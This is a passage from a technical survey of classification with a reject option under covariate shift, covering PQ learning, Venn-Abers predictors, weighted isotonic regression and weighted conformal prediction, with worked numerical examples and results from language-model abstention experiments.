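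The learner needs the unlabelled target inputs because almost any trained classifier has some small region of errors that its training data missed, and the target could concentrate there. A rule fixed in advance would answer all of those inputs, whereas a learner that sees them can detect a suspicious cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then looks for another function in the class that agrees with the classifier on the source data but disagrees with it on many target inputs. The source labels don't determine which is right, so Rejectron abstains wherever they disagree and repeats the search.

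This protection requires more data. Let d be the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class is, and n the number of cases in each sample. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error bound is √(d/n), compared with d/n for ordinary learning without shift. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, these are 0.032 and 0.001. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better when both rates have to be small.

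Putting a price on abstention avoids that penalty. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, choose abstentions to minimise the worst possible cost over every function in the class that fits the source labels. They prove that

expected cost ≤ c × total variation distance + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

With c = 0.2, the example's distance of 0.5, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.100 + 0.030 = 0.130. Only the group shares carry over from the example, because its labels are random within each group. If no importance weight exceeds k, a second bound drops the first term and multiplies the other by k. With k = 5, the second bound is 0.149, slightly worse than the first. At n = 100,000 it falls to 0.018, while the first bound is still 0.104. Given overlap and enough data, the loss due to the shift can therefore fall towards zero, but where overlap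 fails, the system continues to incur losses from abstaining.

Computation is a harder obstacle than sample size. Rejectron must repeatedly find the function with the fewest errors on a noisy dataset, which is infeasible even for some simple classes. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), Kalai and Kanade replace this step with an easier problem that tolerates noise in only one direction, and prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as that problem. PQ learning still appears hard even for rules of the form "feature 1 AND feature 4 AND feature 9", which are easy to learn without shift. An efficient PQ learner for these rules would also yield an efficient learner for ORs of them, known as DNFs, and finding one was still an open problem in May 2026.

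*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first reject-option algorithms whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features, for source inputs that are Gaussian or uniform. The method finds regions that consist almost entirely of unfamiliar target inputs and abstains there.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach by searching separately among the inputs the classifier labels 0 and those it labels 1. For a DNF of size s over m features, the earlier running time was about m to the power √s. The new running time is m to a power of order (log s)² when the source inputs are uniform and the error and abstention rates are fixed.

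Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting the whole target when it looks different is no easier than judging each input, if the source distribution can be anything. They convert any efficient algorithm for the first task into one for the second. They also showed that the learner can avoid the hardness for halfspaces, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, if it can request labels for source inputs of its choice before it sees the target.

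*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to sequences of actions, such as driving. Its system imitates an expert and stops as soon as any of a small set of alternative policies, all consistent with the demonstrations, would act differently. If Rejectron ran separately at each step, the number of demonstrations needed would grow with the square of the sequence length. Checking whole sequences removes that dependence when total costs stay bounded.

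### Language and multimodal models under shift

For language models, the evidence is experimental. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a customer's message. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and chose thresholds meant to keep selective risk below 10%. They then applied the thresholds in nine shifted settings, with three training runs each. Some settings introduced new subject matter, while others changed the label frequencies or the list of options, so not all were covariate shifts. The "learned score" in the table combines the top probability, its margin over the runner-up, the entropy and the number of options.

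| Rule | 0.6B: answer rate | 0.6B: mean risk | 0.6B: tests over 10% | 4B: answer rate | 4B: mean risk | 4B: tests over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Answer if the conformal set has one label | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| Learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

On the smaller model, the learned score cut the violations from 15 to 5, but it ordered the inputs within each setting hardly any better than the top probability did (average AURC of 0.228, compared with 0.229). Saeed and colleagues say this is likely because one threshold on the top probability does not suit tasks with very different numbers of options. The problem came from applying one task's threshold to another, as with the 5% cap in the three-group example.

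In other cases no threshold would have helped much. On two datasets with many options, banking queries and financial tweets, the smaller model got 30–60% of decisions wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, their full system abstained only about 40% of the time.

Distance from familiar data did not help either. Adding it to the learned score increased the violations on the larger model from 3 to 9, although the calibration data also differed between the two versions. On its own, distance ranked errors barely better than chance. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and the model gave confident wrong answers to some familiar-looking questions. Heng and Soh also found that plain distance to the training data did worse than the largest probability. Distance became useful only when they compared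 the cases the classifier got right with those it got wrong.

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested how abstention changes when a model has less visual evidence. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, by then an older model, 300 questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames and then with 6. With the confidence threshold fixed at 0.71, the model's answer rate fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while selective risk barely moved, from 9.4% to 9.3%. Ortiz still counts this as a failure, because average confidence fell by only about 3% when two thirds of the frames were removed.

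That standard is too strict. Calibrated confidence should change only as much as accuracy does, and the error rate without a threshold rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%. Ortiz's test with frames from only the first half of each video is stronger evidence. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of the chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861, so overconfidence nearly doubled.

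How well abstention works also depends on the size of the shift. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested small language models that pick out names in financial text. On familiar text, answering only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence scores cut the share with an error from 34.3% to below 2%. Under a moderate shift, abstention cut it from 58.8% to roughly 15–25%, with few sentences answered. Under the largest shift, the models made errors in about 95% of sentences, and no confidence score could be used to select a usefully large set of correct answers.

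A low error rate among answered cases can also overstate a system's overall accuracy, because those cases tend to be easier. *SIFT* (2026) describes a verifier that checks the written reasoning of language models and abstains on 51% of cases under shift. It abstains more often on reasoning that is long, is in another language, comes from another model, or ends in a wrong answer. Its accuracy on the remaining 49% is therefore not comparable with that of a verifier that judges every case. For a fair comparison, both verifiers must have the same answer rate.

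## Venn-Abers predictors and the width of a probability pair

Chow's rule compares a probability with a threshold, but many classifiers only produce a score, a number that tends to be higher when class 1 is more likely. Calibration uses labelled data to convert scores into probabilities. When few labelled cases have scores similar to a new case's, its probability depends on only a few labels, and a single probability does not show how few. A Venn-Abers predictor returns two probabilities of class 1, p0 and p1, which tend to be further apart where calibration data are scarce.

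### Isotonic regression

Both probabilities come from isotonic regression, which fits a function that never assigns a lower probability to a higher score. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn–Abers Predictors*, describe the standard algorithm:

1. Sort the calibration cases by score, and group any that have the same score. Assign each group the share of its cases that are positive, meaning that their label is 1.
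2. If a group has a larger share than the next group up, merge the two into one block and assign it the share of positives in the whole block.
3. Repeat until the shares never fall as the score rises.

Suppose the model in the three-group example gives all inputs in a group the same score, lowest for C and highest for A. A calibration set of 100 cases has 6 positives out of 10 in C, 17 out of 20 in B and 69 out of 70 in A. The shares of positives, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.986, rise with the score, so the algorithm keeps each group as a separate block. If C had 9 positives instead, its share of 0.90 would exceed B's 0.85, and the algorithm would merge the two groups and assign both a probability of 26/30, or 0.867.

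Every fitted value is therefore the mean label of its block, and the calibration proof below rests on this property.

Isotonic regression can be badly overconfident at the ends of the scale. If all 70 cases in A had been positive, it would assign A a probability of exactly 1. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so a single new negative case in A would then have an infinite loss. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, show that under realistic conditions an infinite log loss becomes almost certain once the test set is large enough.

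### Two fits for each input

Vovk and Petej's remedy is to add the new input to the calibration data and see how much its unknown label matters. They named the method partly after Venn predictors, a broader family to which it belongs, and partly after the initials of the statisticians who introduced isotonic regression. Their original version retrains the whole model for each new input. The inductive version by Vovk and colleagues trains it only once:

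1. Split the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set, and train the model on the training set.
2. Compute the model's score for each calibration case and for the new input.
3. Add the new input to the calibration set with the label 0, and fit isotonic regression. The fitted value at the new input is p0.
4. Change that label to 1 and fit again. The fitted value is now p1.

For a new input from B, the two fits give 17/21 and 18/21, so the pair is (0.81, 0.86). The pair is (0.97, 0.99) for A and (0.55, 0.64) for C. Even if all 70 calibration cases in A were positive, p0 would still be below 1, at 70/71.

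If a block has n calibration cases and stays the same in both fits, the width p1 − p0 is 1/(n + 1). The width can differ if the blocks change between the fits. Suppose again that C has 9 positives out of 10. For a new input from C, the label 0 gives 9/11, or 0.82, which is below B's 0.85, so B and C stay separate. The label 1 gives 10/11, which is above 0.85, so B and C merge and p1 is 27/31, or 0.87. The width is then 0.05, instead of the 1/11, or 0.09, it would be if C stayed separate in both fits.

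The probability pair depends only on where the new score falls among the calibration scores, so the algorithm can compute every possible pair in advance. It can then look up the pair for each new input with a binary search instead of running two fits.

### Why one of the two is calibrated

Assume that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Now suppose someone adds the new case with its true label Y, shuffles all n + 1 cases and fits isotonic regression. The fit ignores the order of the cases, so the blocks are the same whichever case is the new one. Given only the shuffled collection, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. If its fitted value is p, it is equally likely to be any of the cases with that value, and a share p of those are positive. Therefore

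P(Y = 1 | fitted value = p) = p,

which is perfect calibration. The algorithm has already computed this fit, because the true label is either 0 or 1. The calibrated probability is p0 if Y is 0 and p1 if Y is 1.

For example, suppose B contains 21 cases, including the new one, and 18 are positive. If the new case is positive, the calibration set has 17 positives out of 20, and p1 is 18/21. If it is negative, the calibration set has 18 positives out of 20, and p0 is 18/21. The calibrated member is 18/21 either way, which is also the chance that the new case is positive.

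Vovk and Petej also prove that, under mild conditions, any predictor that does not depend on the order of the data and contains a perfectly calibrated member in this sense must contain the output of some Venn predictor. Returning more than one number is therefore close to unavoidable.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The unknown label determines which probability in the pair is calibrated, so the user cannot identify it at prediction time. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, regard the result mainly as theoretical guidance, because the user still does not know which number to report.

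Useless predictions can also satisfy the guarantee. If every case is its own block, the pair is always (0, 1), and the calibrated member is the true label. If all 100 calibration cases form one block, with 92 positives, every input gets the pair (0.91, 0.92), even though C's true probability is 0.60. The pair is useful only if it is narrow and the blocks separate easy inputs from hard ones.

Calibration here holds on average over both calibration sets and inputs. van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, call this marginal calibration, as opposed to calibration given the designer's particular calibration set. Any one set can be misleading. If nine of the ten cases from C happen to be positive, the pair is (0.82, 0.87), far above the true 0.60.

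The pair is therefore not a confidence interval for the probability of class 1 given x, and its width understates the sampling error. With 20 cases in B, the width is 0.048, while the standard error of the observed share of positives is about 0.08. With 2,000 cases and the same share, the width is 0.0005 and the standard error 0.008. For n cases in B, the width shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only to 1/√n.

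Genuine confidence intervals require much more data. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound for the probability of class 1 in each of a fixed set of bins. With three bins, 90% confidence and 85% positives in B, a margin of 0.05 requires about 920 calibration cases in B. They also prove that no method can give useful intervals for a continuous score without assumptions about the distribution. If a method's intervals have at least a 90% chance of containing the probability of class 1 given the score, under every distribution, then their average width must be at least 0.4 under some distribution.

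### Merging the pair into one probability

Some uses require a single probability. Vovk and colleagues choose the p that minimises the worst extra log loss compared with the calibrated member. If the label is 1, the extra loss is log(p1/p). If it is 0, the extra loss is log((1 − p0)/(1 − p)). Raising p reduces one and increases the other, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal, which gives

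p = p1/(1 − p0 + p1).

For B, the merged probability is 18/22, or 0.82. In a fixed block with k positives among n cases, the formula reduces to (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the fraction of positives after adding one positive and one negative case to the block. This pulls the merged probability towards 0.5, most strongly in small blocks, and keeps it from being exactly 0 or 1.

Merging p0 and p1 into a single probability p loses the guarantee, because p generally equals neither of them. Gupta and colleagues tried to prove that the midpoint of the pair is calibrated to within half the width, but their example suggests that no such result can hold in general. If there are no features and only one block, the calibration error is the distance between the prediction and the true share of positives. That distance is typically of order 1/√n, while the width is 1/(n + 1).

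A designer can also divide the labelled data into several folds, use each fold once for calibration, and merge the resulting probability pairs. Vovk and colleagues call this a cross Venn-Abers predictor. It uses all the data for both training and calibration, but the proof of calibration does not cover it, so the evidence that it is calibrated is experimental.

### Abstaining when the pair straddles a threshold

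The system answers 1 if both members of the pair are above 1 − c, answers 0 if both are below c, and abstains otherwise. Whenever it answers, Chow's rule gives the same answer for either member, so it does not matter which one is calibrated.

At c = 0.2, the system answers in B because 0.81 and 0.86 are both above 0.8. Suppose instead the calibration set has only ten cases from B, and eight are positive. The pair is then (8/11, 9/11), or about (0.73, 0.82), and the system abstains because 0.8 lies between the two values.

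This rule is only slightly more cautious than a threshold on the observed share of positives. In a fixed block, it requires the share to stay above 0.8 after adding one more negative case. Ten positives out of 12, a share of 0.83, would fail because 10/13 is 0.77. But with 20 cases, both rules require at least 17 positives. If the true probability is 0.85, there will be at least that many only about 65% of the time, so the system would needlessly abstain in B for about a third of calibration sets.

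Abstaining in B is a fairly small mistake. It adds 0.20 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.010 to the expected loss on the source and 0.015 on the target, while answering in C adds 0.020 and 0.100.

The calibration result also implies a bound on errors. Take an input that the system wrongly assigns to class 1. Its label is 0, so p0 is the calibrated member, and p0 is above 1 − c. Among all inputs whose calibrated member is above 1 − c, at most a share c have the label 0. These inputs are the ones that the system answers with 1, plus some whose pair straddles 1 − c. The same argument applies to class 0, so

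P(wrong answer) ≤ c × (answer rate + share of inputs whose pair straddles a threshold).

If the system answers 85% of inputs and the pair straddles a threshold for another 5%, its selective risk is at most 0.2 × 0.90/0.85, or 21%. The bound is loose because most answered inputs are far from the threshold. It also holds only on average over calibration sets, so it does not guarantee the error rate for any particular set.

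### Evidence on calibration quality

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five calibration methods on 21 classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to recent neural networks for tabular data. They used the two-class problems in the TabArena collection. The methods included isotonic regression, Venn-Abers and two that fit smooth curves (Platt scaling and beta calibration).

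Venn-Abers reduced log loss the most, by 14.2% on average, compared with 13.7% for beta calibration and 9.8% for Platt scaling. Isotonic regression slightly increased log loss, but it reduced the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and label, by 3.7%, almost as much as Venn-Abers (4.1%). Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does, and Venn-Abers should help with those errors.

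Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Beta calibration improved log loss in 67.1% of cases and Venn-Abers in 63.2%, but Venn-Abers produced fewer extreme deteriorations. Some of the strongest models, including CatBoost and TabICL, ranked ahead of their calibrated versions. This may be partly because holding out data for calibration left less for training. Venn-Abers also increased processor time at prediction by 139.5% on average.

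On one calibration measure, the best-ranked model was a baseline that predicted the overall class frequencies for every input. However well calibrated, such a model is useless for abstention because its identical predictions give no basis for choosing which inputs to reject.

Log loss and the Brier score are computed from a single probability, so these results give little information about the width of the pair. The study did not test abstention, and it assumed that calibration and test data came from the same distribution.

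### More classes and numerical labels

With L classes, a Venn predictor makes L predictions, one for each label the new input might have. Each prediction assigns a probability to every class, and the one based on the true label is perfectly calibrated. Under the same abstention rule, the system returns a label only if all L predictions give it a probability above 1 − c. Isotonic regression needs inputs ordered by a score, but a Venn predictor can use other groupings, such as bins based on the model's most probable label, as long as the groupings don't depend on the order of the cases. Many classes require many fits, and small groups can make the predictions differ widely.

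For numerical labels within known limits, *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) fits isotonic regression twice, setting the test label to its lowest and then its highest possible value. The two results enclose a calibrated estimate of the mean label. Van der Laan and Alaa extend the approach to other loss functions, including those used to predict quantiles.

Unbounded labels need an extra step, because an infinite test label would give an infinite interval. Petej and Vovk (2026), in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, clip extreme labels to less extreme values from the calibration set. Their guarantee applies to the test label after the same kind of clipping. With 999 calibration cases and the mildest setting, clipping changes the test label at most 0.2% of the time.

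Petej and Vovk then merged the intervals into single predictions and compared them with those of the original models. The improvement was smaller than they had hoped and disappeared on smaller datasets. These intervals also concern a mean, so an operator deciding whether to abstain cannot infer from a narrow interval that the label itself will be close to the prediction.

### When one score covers different inputs

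Covariate shift does not affect Chow's rule if r(x) is known for every input. It can affect a rule that uses a calibrated score, because inputs with different probabilities can have the same score. Suppose group B consists of two types of input, B1 and B2, to which the model gives the same score.

| Part of B | Probability of class 1 | Share of B on source | Share of B on target | Weight w(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
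| B1 | 0.95 | 75% | 25% | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0.55 | 25% | 75% | 4.5 |

On the source, the probability of class 1 in B is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.85, as before. On the target, it is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.65. The weights reflect the growth of B from 20% to 30% of all inputs, with B1 falling from 15% to 7.5% and B2 rising from 5% to 22.5%.

At c = 0.2, a system calibrated on the source still answers in B, where it is now wrong 35% of the time. Its expected cost on the target is

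0.20 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.209,

which is worse than never answering (0.2) and much worse than abstaining in B as well as C (0.164). The covariate-shift assumption still holds for the inputs themselves, but not for the score, which is all that the calibrator uses.

The ordinary width does not depend on the target distribution: with 2,000 calibration cases in B, 85% of them positive, the pair is always (0.8496, 0.8501). *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) nevertheless uses the width to measure uncertainty in predicting drivers' lane changes, though it acknowledges that the formal guarantee does not strictly apply there. The width can still indicate that few calibration cases had similar scores, but not whether those cases differed in kind from the target cases.

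Pampari and Ermon (2020) demonstrated the same failure on synthetic data in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*. They used isotonic regression to calibrate a small neural network on the source. Almost all target inputs with a calibrated probability between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive. Here the error was underconfidence, so a system using Chow's rule at c = 0.2 would have abstained on inputs it could safely have answered.

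If the designer can distinguish B1 from B2, calibrating them separately solves the problem without weights. Van der Laan and Alaa propose a version of Venn calibration that covers several subgroups at once. Importance weights can help even when the model's score does not separate the two types, but the recorded features must still separate them, because the weights are computed from x.

### Weighted isotonic regression

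To adapt the method to the target distribution, the designer weights each calibration case and the new input by their importance weights w(x). Isotonic regression then uses weighted shares of positives instead of unweighted ones. Only the ratios between weights matter, so multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change the result.

With correct weights, the calibration proof works again after one change. Take the n + 1 cases with their true labels, and forget which one is new. The new case came from the target and the others from the source. The probability density of this arrangement, with case i as the new one, is

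w(x_i) × the density of drawing all n + 1 cases from the source.

The second factor is the same for every i, so the new case is case i with probability proportional to w(x_i), rather than 1/(n + 1). If the new case's fitted value is p, its chance of being positive is the weighted share of positives among the cases with that value. This share is p, because each block's weighted mean label equals its fitted value. One of the two fits uses the new case's true label, so the probability from that fit, either p0 or p1, is perfectly calibrated on the target.

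Jonkers and Ziegel (2026) published this result in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* as a special case of a theorem about predicted distributions. They believe it is the first calibration guarantee for Venn-Abers predictors under shift. As in the unweighted case, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and does not identify which member of the pair is calibrated.

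Suppose that the 20 calibration cases in B consist of 15 from B1, of which 14 are positive, and 5 from B2, of which 3 are positive. The plain share of positives is 17/20, or 0.85. The weighted share is

(14 × 0.5 + 3 × 4.5)/(15 × 0.5 + 5 × 4.5) = 20.5/30 = 0.68,

which is close to the true target value of 0.65. If B stays a fixed block, the pair for a new input depends on which type it is:

| New input | Its weight | p0 | p1 | Width |
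|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.5 | 20.5/30.5 = 0.67 | 21/30.5 = 0.69 | 0.02 |
| B2 | 4.5 | 20.5/34.5 = 0.59 | 25/34.5 = 0.72 | 0.13 |

Both pairs lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so at c = 0.2 the system now abstains in B. In the full isotonic fit, a B2 input with label 0 brings B just below C's 0.60. The two groups merge, and p0 rises slightly to 0.598.

In a fixed block, the numerators of p0 and p1 differ only by the new input's weight, so

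width = (weight of the new input)/(total weight of the block, including the new input).

This is the test-point share within the block. It also follows from Jonkers and Ziegel's formula for fixed bins, by subtracting the result for one label from the result for the other. If all the weights in a block are equal, they cancel and the width is 1/(n + 1) again. For example, the inputs in group C all have a weight of 5, so weighting does not change C's pair as long as C stays a separate block.

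Weighting therefore matters most in blocks that contain different kinds of input, where the width can serve as a warning. If an input with a weight of 300 fell into B, the width would be 300/330, or 0.91, and the system would abstain. An ordinary Venn-Abers predictor would give that input the same narrow pair as any other in B. The weighted pair still cannot detect conditional shift, because such a shift changes neither the weights nor the old labels.

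The weights are rarely known, and errors in estimating them can easily matter more than the width of the pair. Jonkers and Ziegel therefore give each weight a lower and an upper limit. To get the highest possible probability, they set the weights of positive cases to their upper limits and those of negative cases to their lower limits. They do the reverse for the lowest probability, and use the upper limit for the new input in both calculations. If the limits contain all the true weights with probability 1 − α, the widened pair contains a calibrated probability with probability at least 1 − α.

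Suppose each weight in B could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. For a new B1 input, the pair then widens from (0.67, 0.69) to (0.48, 0.83). More calibration cases of the same kind would not narrow it much, because most of its width comes from uncertainty about the weights. In Jonkers and Ziegel's synthetic experiment, the intervals did narrow as the samples grew, because the larger samples also improved the estimated weights.

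### Comparison with weighted binning

Gupta and colleagues take a different approach to the same problem. They divide the scores into bins with roughly equal numbers of source cases, using separate data to set the boundaries, and report one number for each bin, the weighted share of positives. If all weights are known and lie between L and U, then with probability at least 1 − α every bin's error on the target is at most

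K × (U/L)² × √(m ln(6m/α)/(2n)),

where m is the number of bins, n the number of calibration cases and K an unspecified constant. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than Venn-Abers offers. It concerns a number that the user actually sees, and it holds for most calibration sets individually, not just on average over them.

The drawback of this bound is its factor of (U/L)². In the three-group example, the weights run from 0.286 to 5, so U/L is 17.5 and the factor is 306. Even if K were 1, with three bins and α = 0.1, it would take about 290 million calibration cases to bring the bound down to 0.05. Actual errors are likely to be far smaller, but the bound is too loose to justify an abstention threshold at realistic sample sizes. The weighted Venn-Abers guarantee holds for any number of cases and needs no upper limit on the weights, though a probability pair dominated by one large weight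 may be too wide to use.

In a simulation with three features, Gupta and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies on the target. The gap was 0.023 for an uncalibrated random forest, 0.047 after ordinary binning on source data, and 0.017 after binning with estimated weights. Calibrating on the source without weights was therefore worse than not calibrating, and the estimated weights were accurate enough to correct this. The researchers described the simulation, which used 7,840 calibration cases and a shift they had designed themselves, as a proof of concept.

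Weighting also works with smoother calibrators. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, used it to fit temperature scaling, which needs less data than a set of bins because it has only one parameter. Their bound on the target calibration error multiplies the error in estimating the weights by (1 + U)⁴, or 1,296 when the largest weight is 5. Gupta and colleagues prove that no calibrator that always maps different scores to different probabilities, as temperature scaling does, can guarantee calibration for every distribution, even with unlimited data and no shift. Binning and isotonic regression avoid this limit by giving many scores the same probability, which is also how B1 and B2 can get the same probability.

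## Split conformal prediction with importance weights

Split conformal prediction gives the system a set of labels, whereas a Venn-Abers predictor gives it two probabilities to compare with the abstention cost. The user picks an error level α, and the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is. Covariate shift breaks this guarantee, but importance weights can restore it.

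### The algorithm and its guarantee

The method needs a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that says how badly label y fits input x according to the model. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for that label, so a label with probability 0.85 has a score of 0.15. The steps are:

1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data and fix the score function.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases, using its true label.
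3. Let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The threshold is the kth smallest score, or infinity if k is greater than n.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The calibration set of 100 cases from the previous section had 69 positives out of 70 in A, 17 out of 20 in B and 6 out of 10 in C. If the model outputs the true probabilities, 69 cases have a score of 0.02, 17 have 0.15, 6 have 0.40 and the other eight have 0.60 or more. At α = 0.1, k is 90.9 rounded up, or 91, and the 91st smallest score is 0.40.

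The proof uses the rank of the new case's true-label score among all n + 1 scores. Under exchangeability, every rank is equally likely, so the score is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

But the system has to set the threshold without knowing the new score, so *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) replaces that score with infinity. Raising a score that is already above a quantile does not move the quantile, so the new score exceeds the threshold computed with infinity exactly when it exceeds the threshold computed from all n + 1 true scores. Without ties, set coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so with 100 cases and α = 0.1 it lies between 90% and 91%.

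The infinite placeholder score matters most when the calibration set is small. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with ten scores and α = 0.1. The plain 90th percentile is the ninth smallest score, and a new case's score falls at or below it with probability 9/11, or 82%. Adding infinity as an eleventh score raises the threshold to the tenth smallest score and the probability to 10/11, or 91%.

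The prediction sets are valid even if the model is poor, but they tend to be large. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

### Answering when the set holds one label

The usual abstention rule is to answer when the prediction set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) study this rule for two classes in *Classification with Reject Option*. They treat a two-label set as a sign of ambiguity, because the model cannot rule out either label, and an empty set as a sign of novelty, because neither label fits.

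With the score used here, let p be the larger class probability and q the threshold. The set has exactly one label when

1 − p ≤ q < p.

The prediction set is empty when q is below 1 − p, and it contains both labels when q is at least p. The table shows what happens on the source as α changes, ignoring sampling error.

| α | Threshold | Set for B | Set for C | Answer rate | Set coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
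| 0.20 | 0.15 | {1} | empty | 90% | 85.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | {1} | {1} | 100% | 91.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | {1} | {0, 1} | 90% | 95.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.85 | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | 70% | 98.6% |

An operator might lower α from 0.2 to 0.1 to make the system more careful, but here that makes it answer in group C and raises its selective risk from 4.9% to 8.4%. At α = 0.2, the set for group C is empty because its two labels are too evenly matched for either to score below 0.15. The group is not novel, since it makes up a tenth of the calibration data. It is more reasonable to treat an empty set as a sign of novelty when the score measures distance from familiar data.

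For two classes, the rule is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty that the user has not chosen directly. If q is at least 0.5, the system abstains when the error probability is 1 − q or more, so the implied penalty is 1 − q. If q is below 0.5, the implied penalty is q. On the source, an α of 0.05 implies a penalty of 0.40, and an α of 0.2 implies 0.15. These penalties depend on the mix of inputs because q is a quantile over that mix.

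Nor is α the error rate among single-label sets, because empty sets always count as misses in set coverage and two-label sets never do.

With many classes, single-label sets can be rare, and the rule discards a two-label set even if it excludes 98 of 100 labels. For this situation, *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a score that balances average set size against the chance that a set has more than one label. Under that trade-off, the best set for a given input always consists of the few most probable labels.

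### Weighted exchangeability

Under covariate shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Group A has low scores and makes up 70% of the source but only 20% of the target, so a threshold computed from the source is too low for the target.

Tibshirani and colleagues replace exchangeability with a weaker condition. They call n + 1 cases weighted exchangeable if their joint density has the form

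f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁),

where reordering the cases does not change g. If every weight function equals 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. Independent draws from different distributions also qualify, as long as they overlap in the right way. Under covariate shift, the weight function is 1 for each calibration case and w(x) for the new case. The definition allows some dependence between cases too, though the general calculation sums over all orderings and quickly becomes infeasible.

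As in the proof for weighted Venn-Abers predictors, once the n + 1 cases are shuffled, the new one is case i with probability

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

For one case from A and one from C, the chance that C is the new one is 5/(5 + 0.286), or 94.6%.

If we sort all n + 1 scores and add up their probabilities pᵢ, starting from the smallest score, the weighted quantile is the score at which the total first reaches 1 − α. Given the shuffled collection, the new score is at or below this quantile with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for every collection, so it also holds on average over collections.

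The new score is again unknown, so infinity takes its place, this time with a share of w(x) divided by the total weight. This is the test-point share. The threshold for input x is then the smallest t such that

(total weight of calibration cases with scores up to t) / (total calibration weight + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

This threshold, unlike the ordinary one, depends on the input x, but only through the weight w(x) in the denominator.

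With this threshold, Tibshirani and colleagues prove that a target input's set contains its true label with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem has five conditions in the split version:

- The calibration cases are independent draws from the source, and the new case is an independent draw from the target.
- The shift is a covariate shift.
- Source and target satisfy the overlap condition.
- The designer knows w(x), at least up to a constant factor.
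- The score function does not depend on the calibration data.

The theorem holds even if the weights have no upper limit. Its condition on w(x) is the hardest to meet because designers usually have to estimate the weights.

Weighting also removes the upper bound on set coverage. Without weights, each case has a share of 1/(n + 1), so coverage cannot exceed the target by much. A heavily weighted case can have a much larger share, and a threshold that has to include it may raise coverage well above the target.

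In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method with a linear model on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five features. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary split conformal intervals covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the known weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

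### The three-group example

The next table lists every combination of group and true label, ordered by score. Each target share is the source share multiplied by the group's weight.

| Group and true label | Score | Source share | Source running total | Target share | Target running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 | 0.02 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| B, 1 | 0.15 | 17.0% | 85.6% | 25.5% | 45.1% |
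| C, 1 | 0.40 | 6.0% | 91.6% | 30.0% | 75.1% |
| C, 0 | 0.60 | 4.0% | 95.6% | 20.0% | 95.1% |
| B, 0 | 0.85 | 3.0% | 98.6% | 4.5% | 99.6% |
| A, 0 | 0.98 | 1.4% | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |

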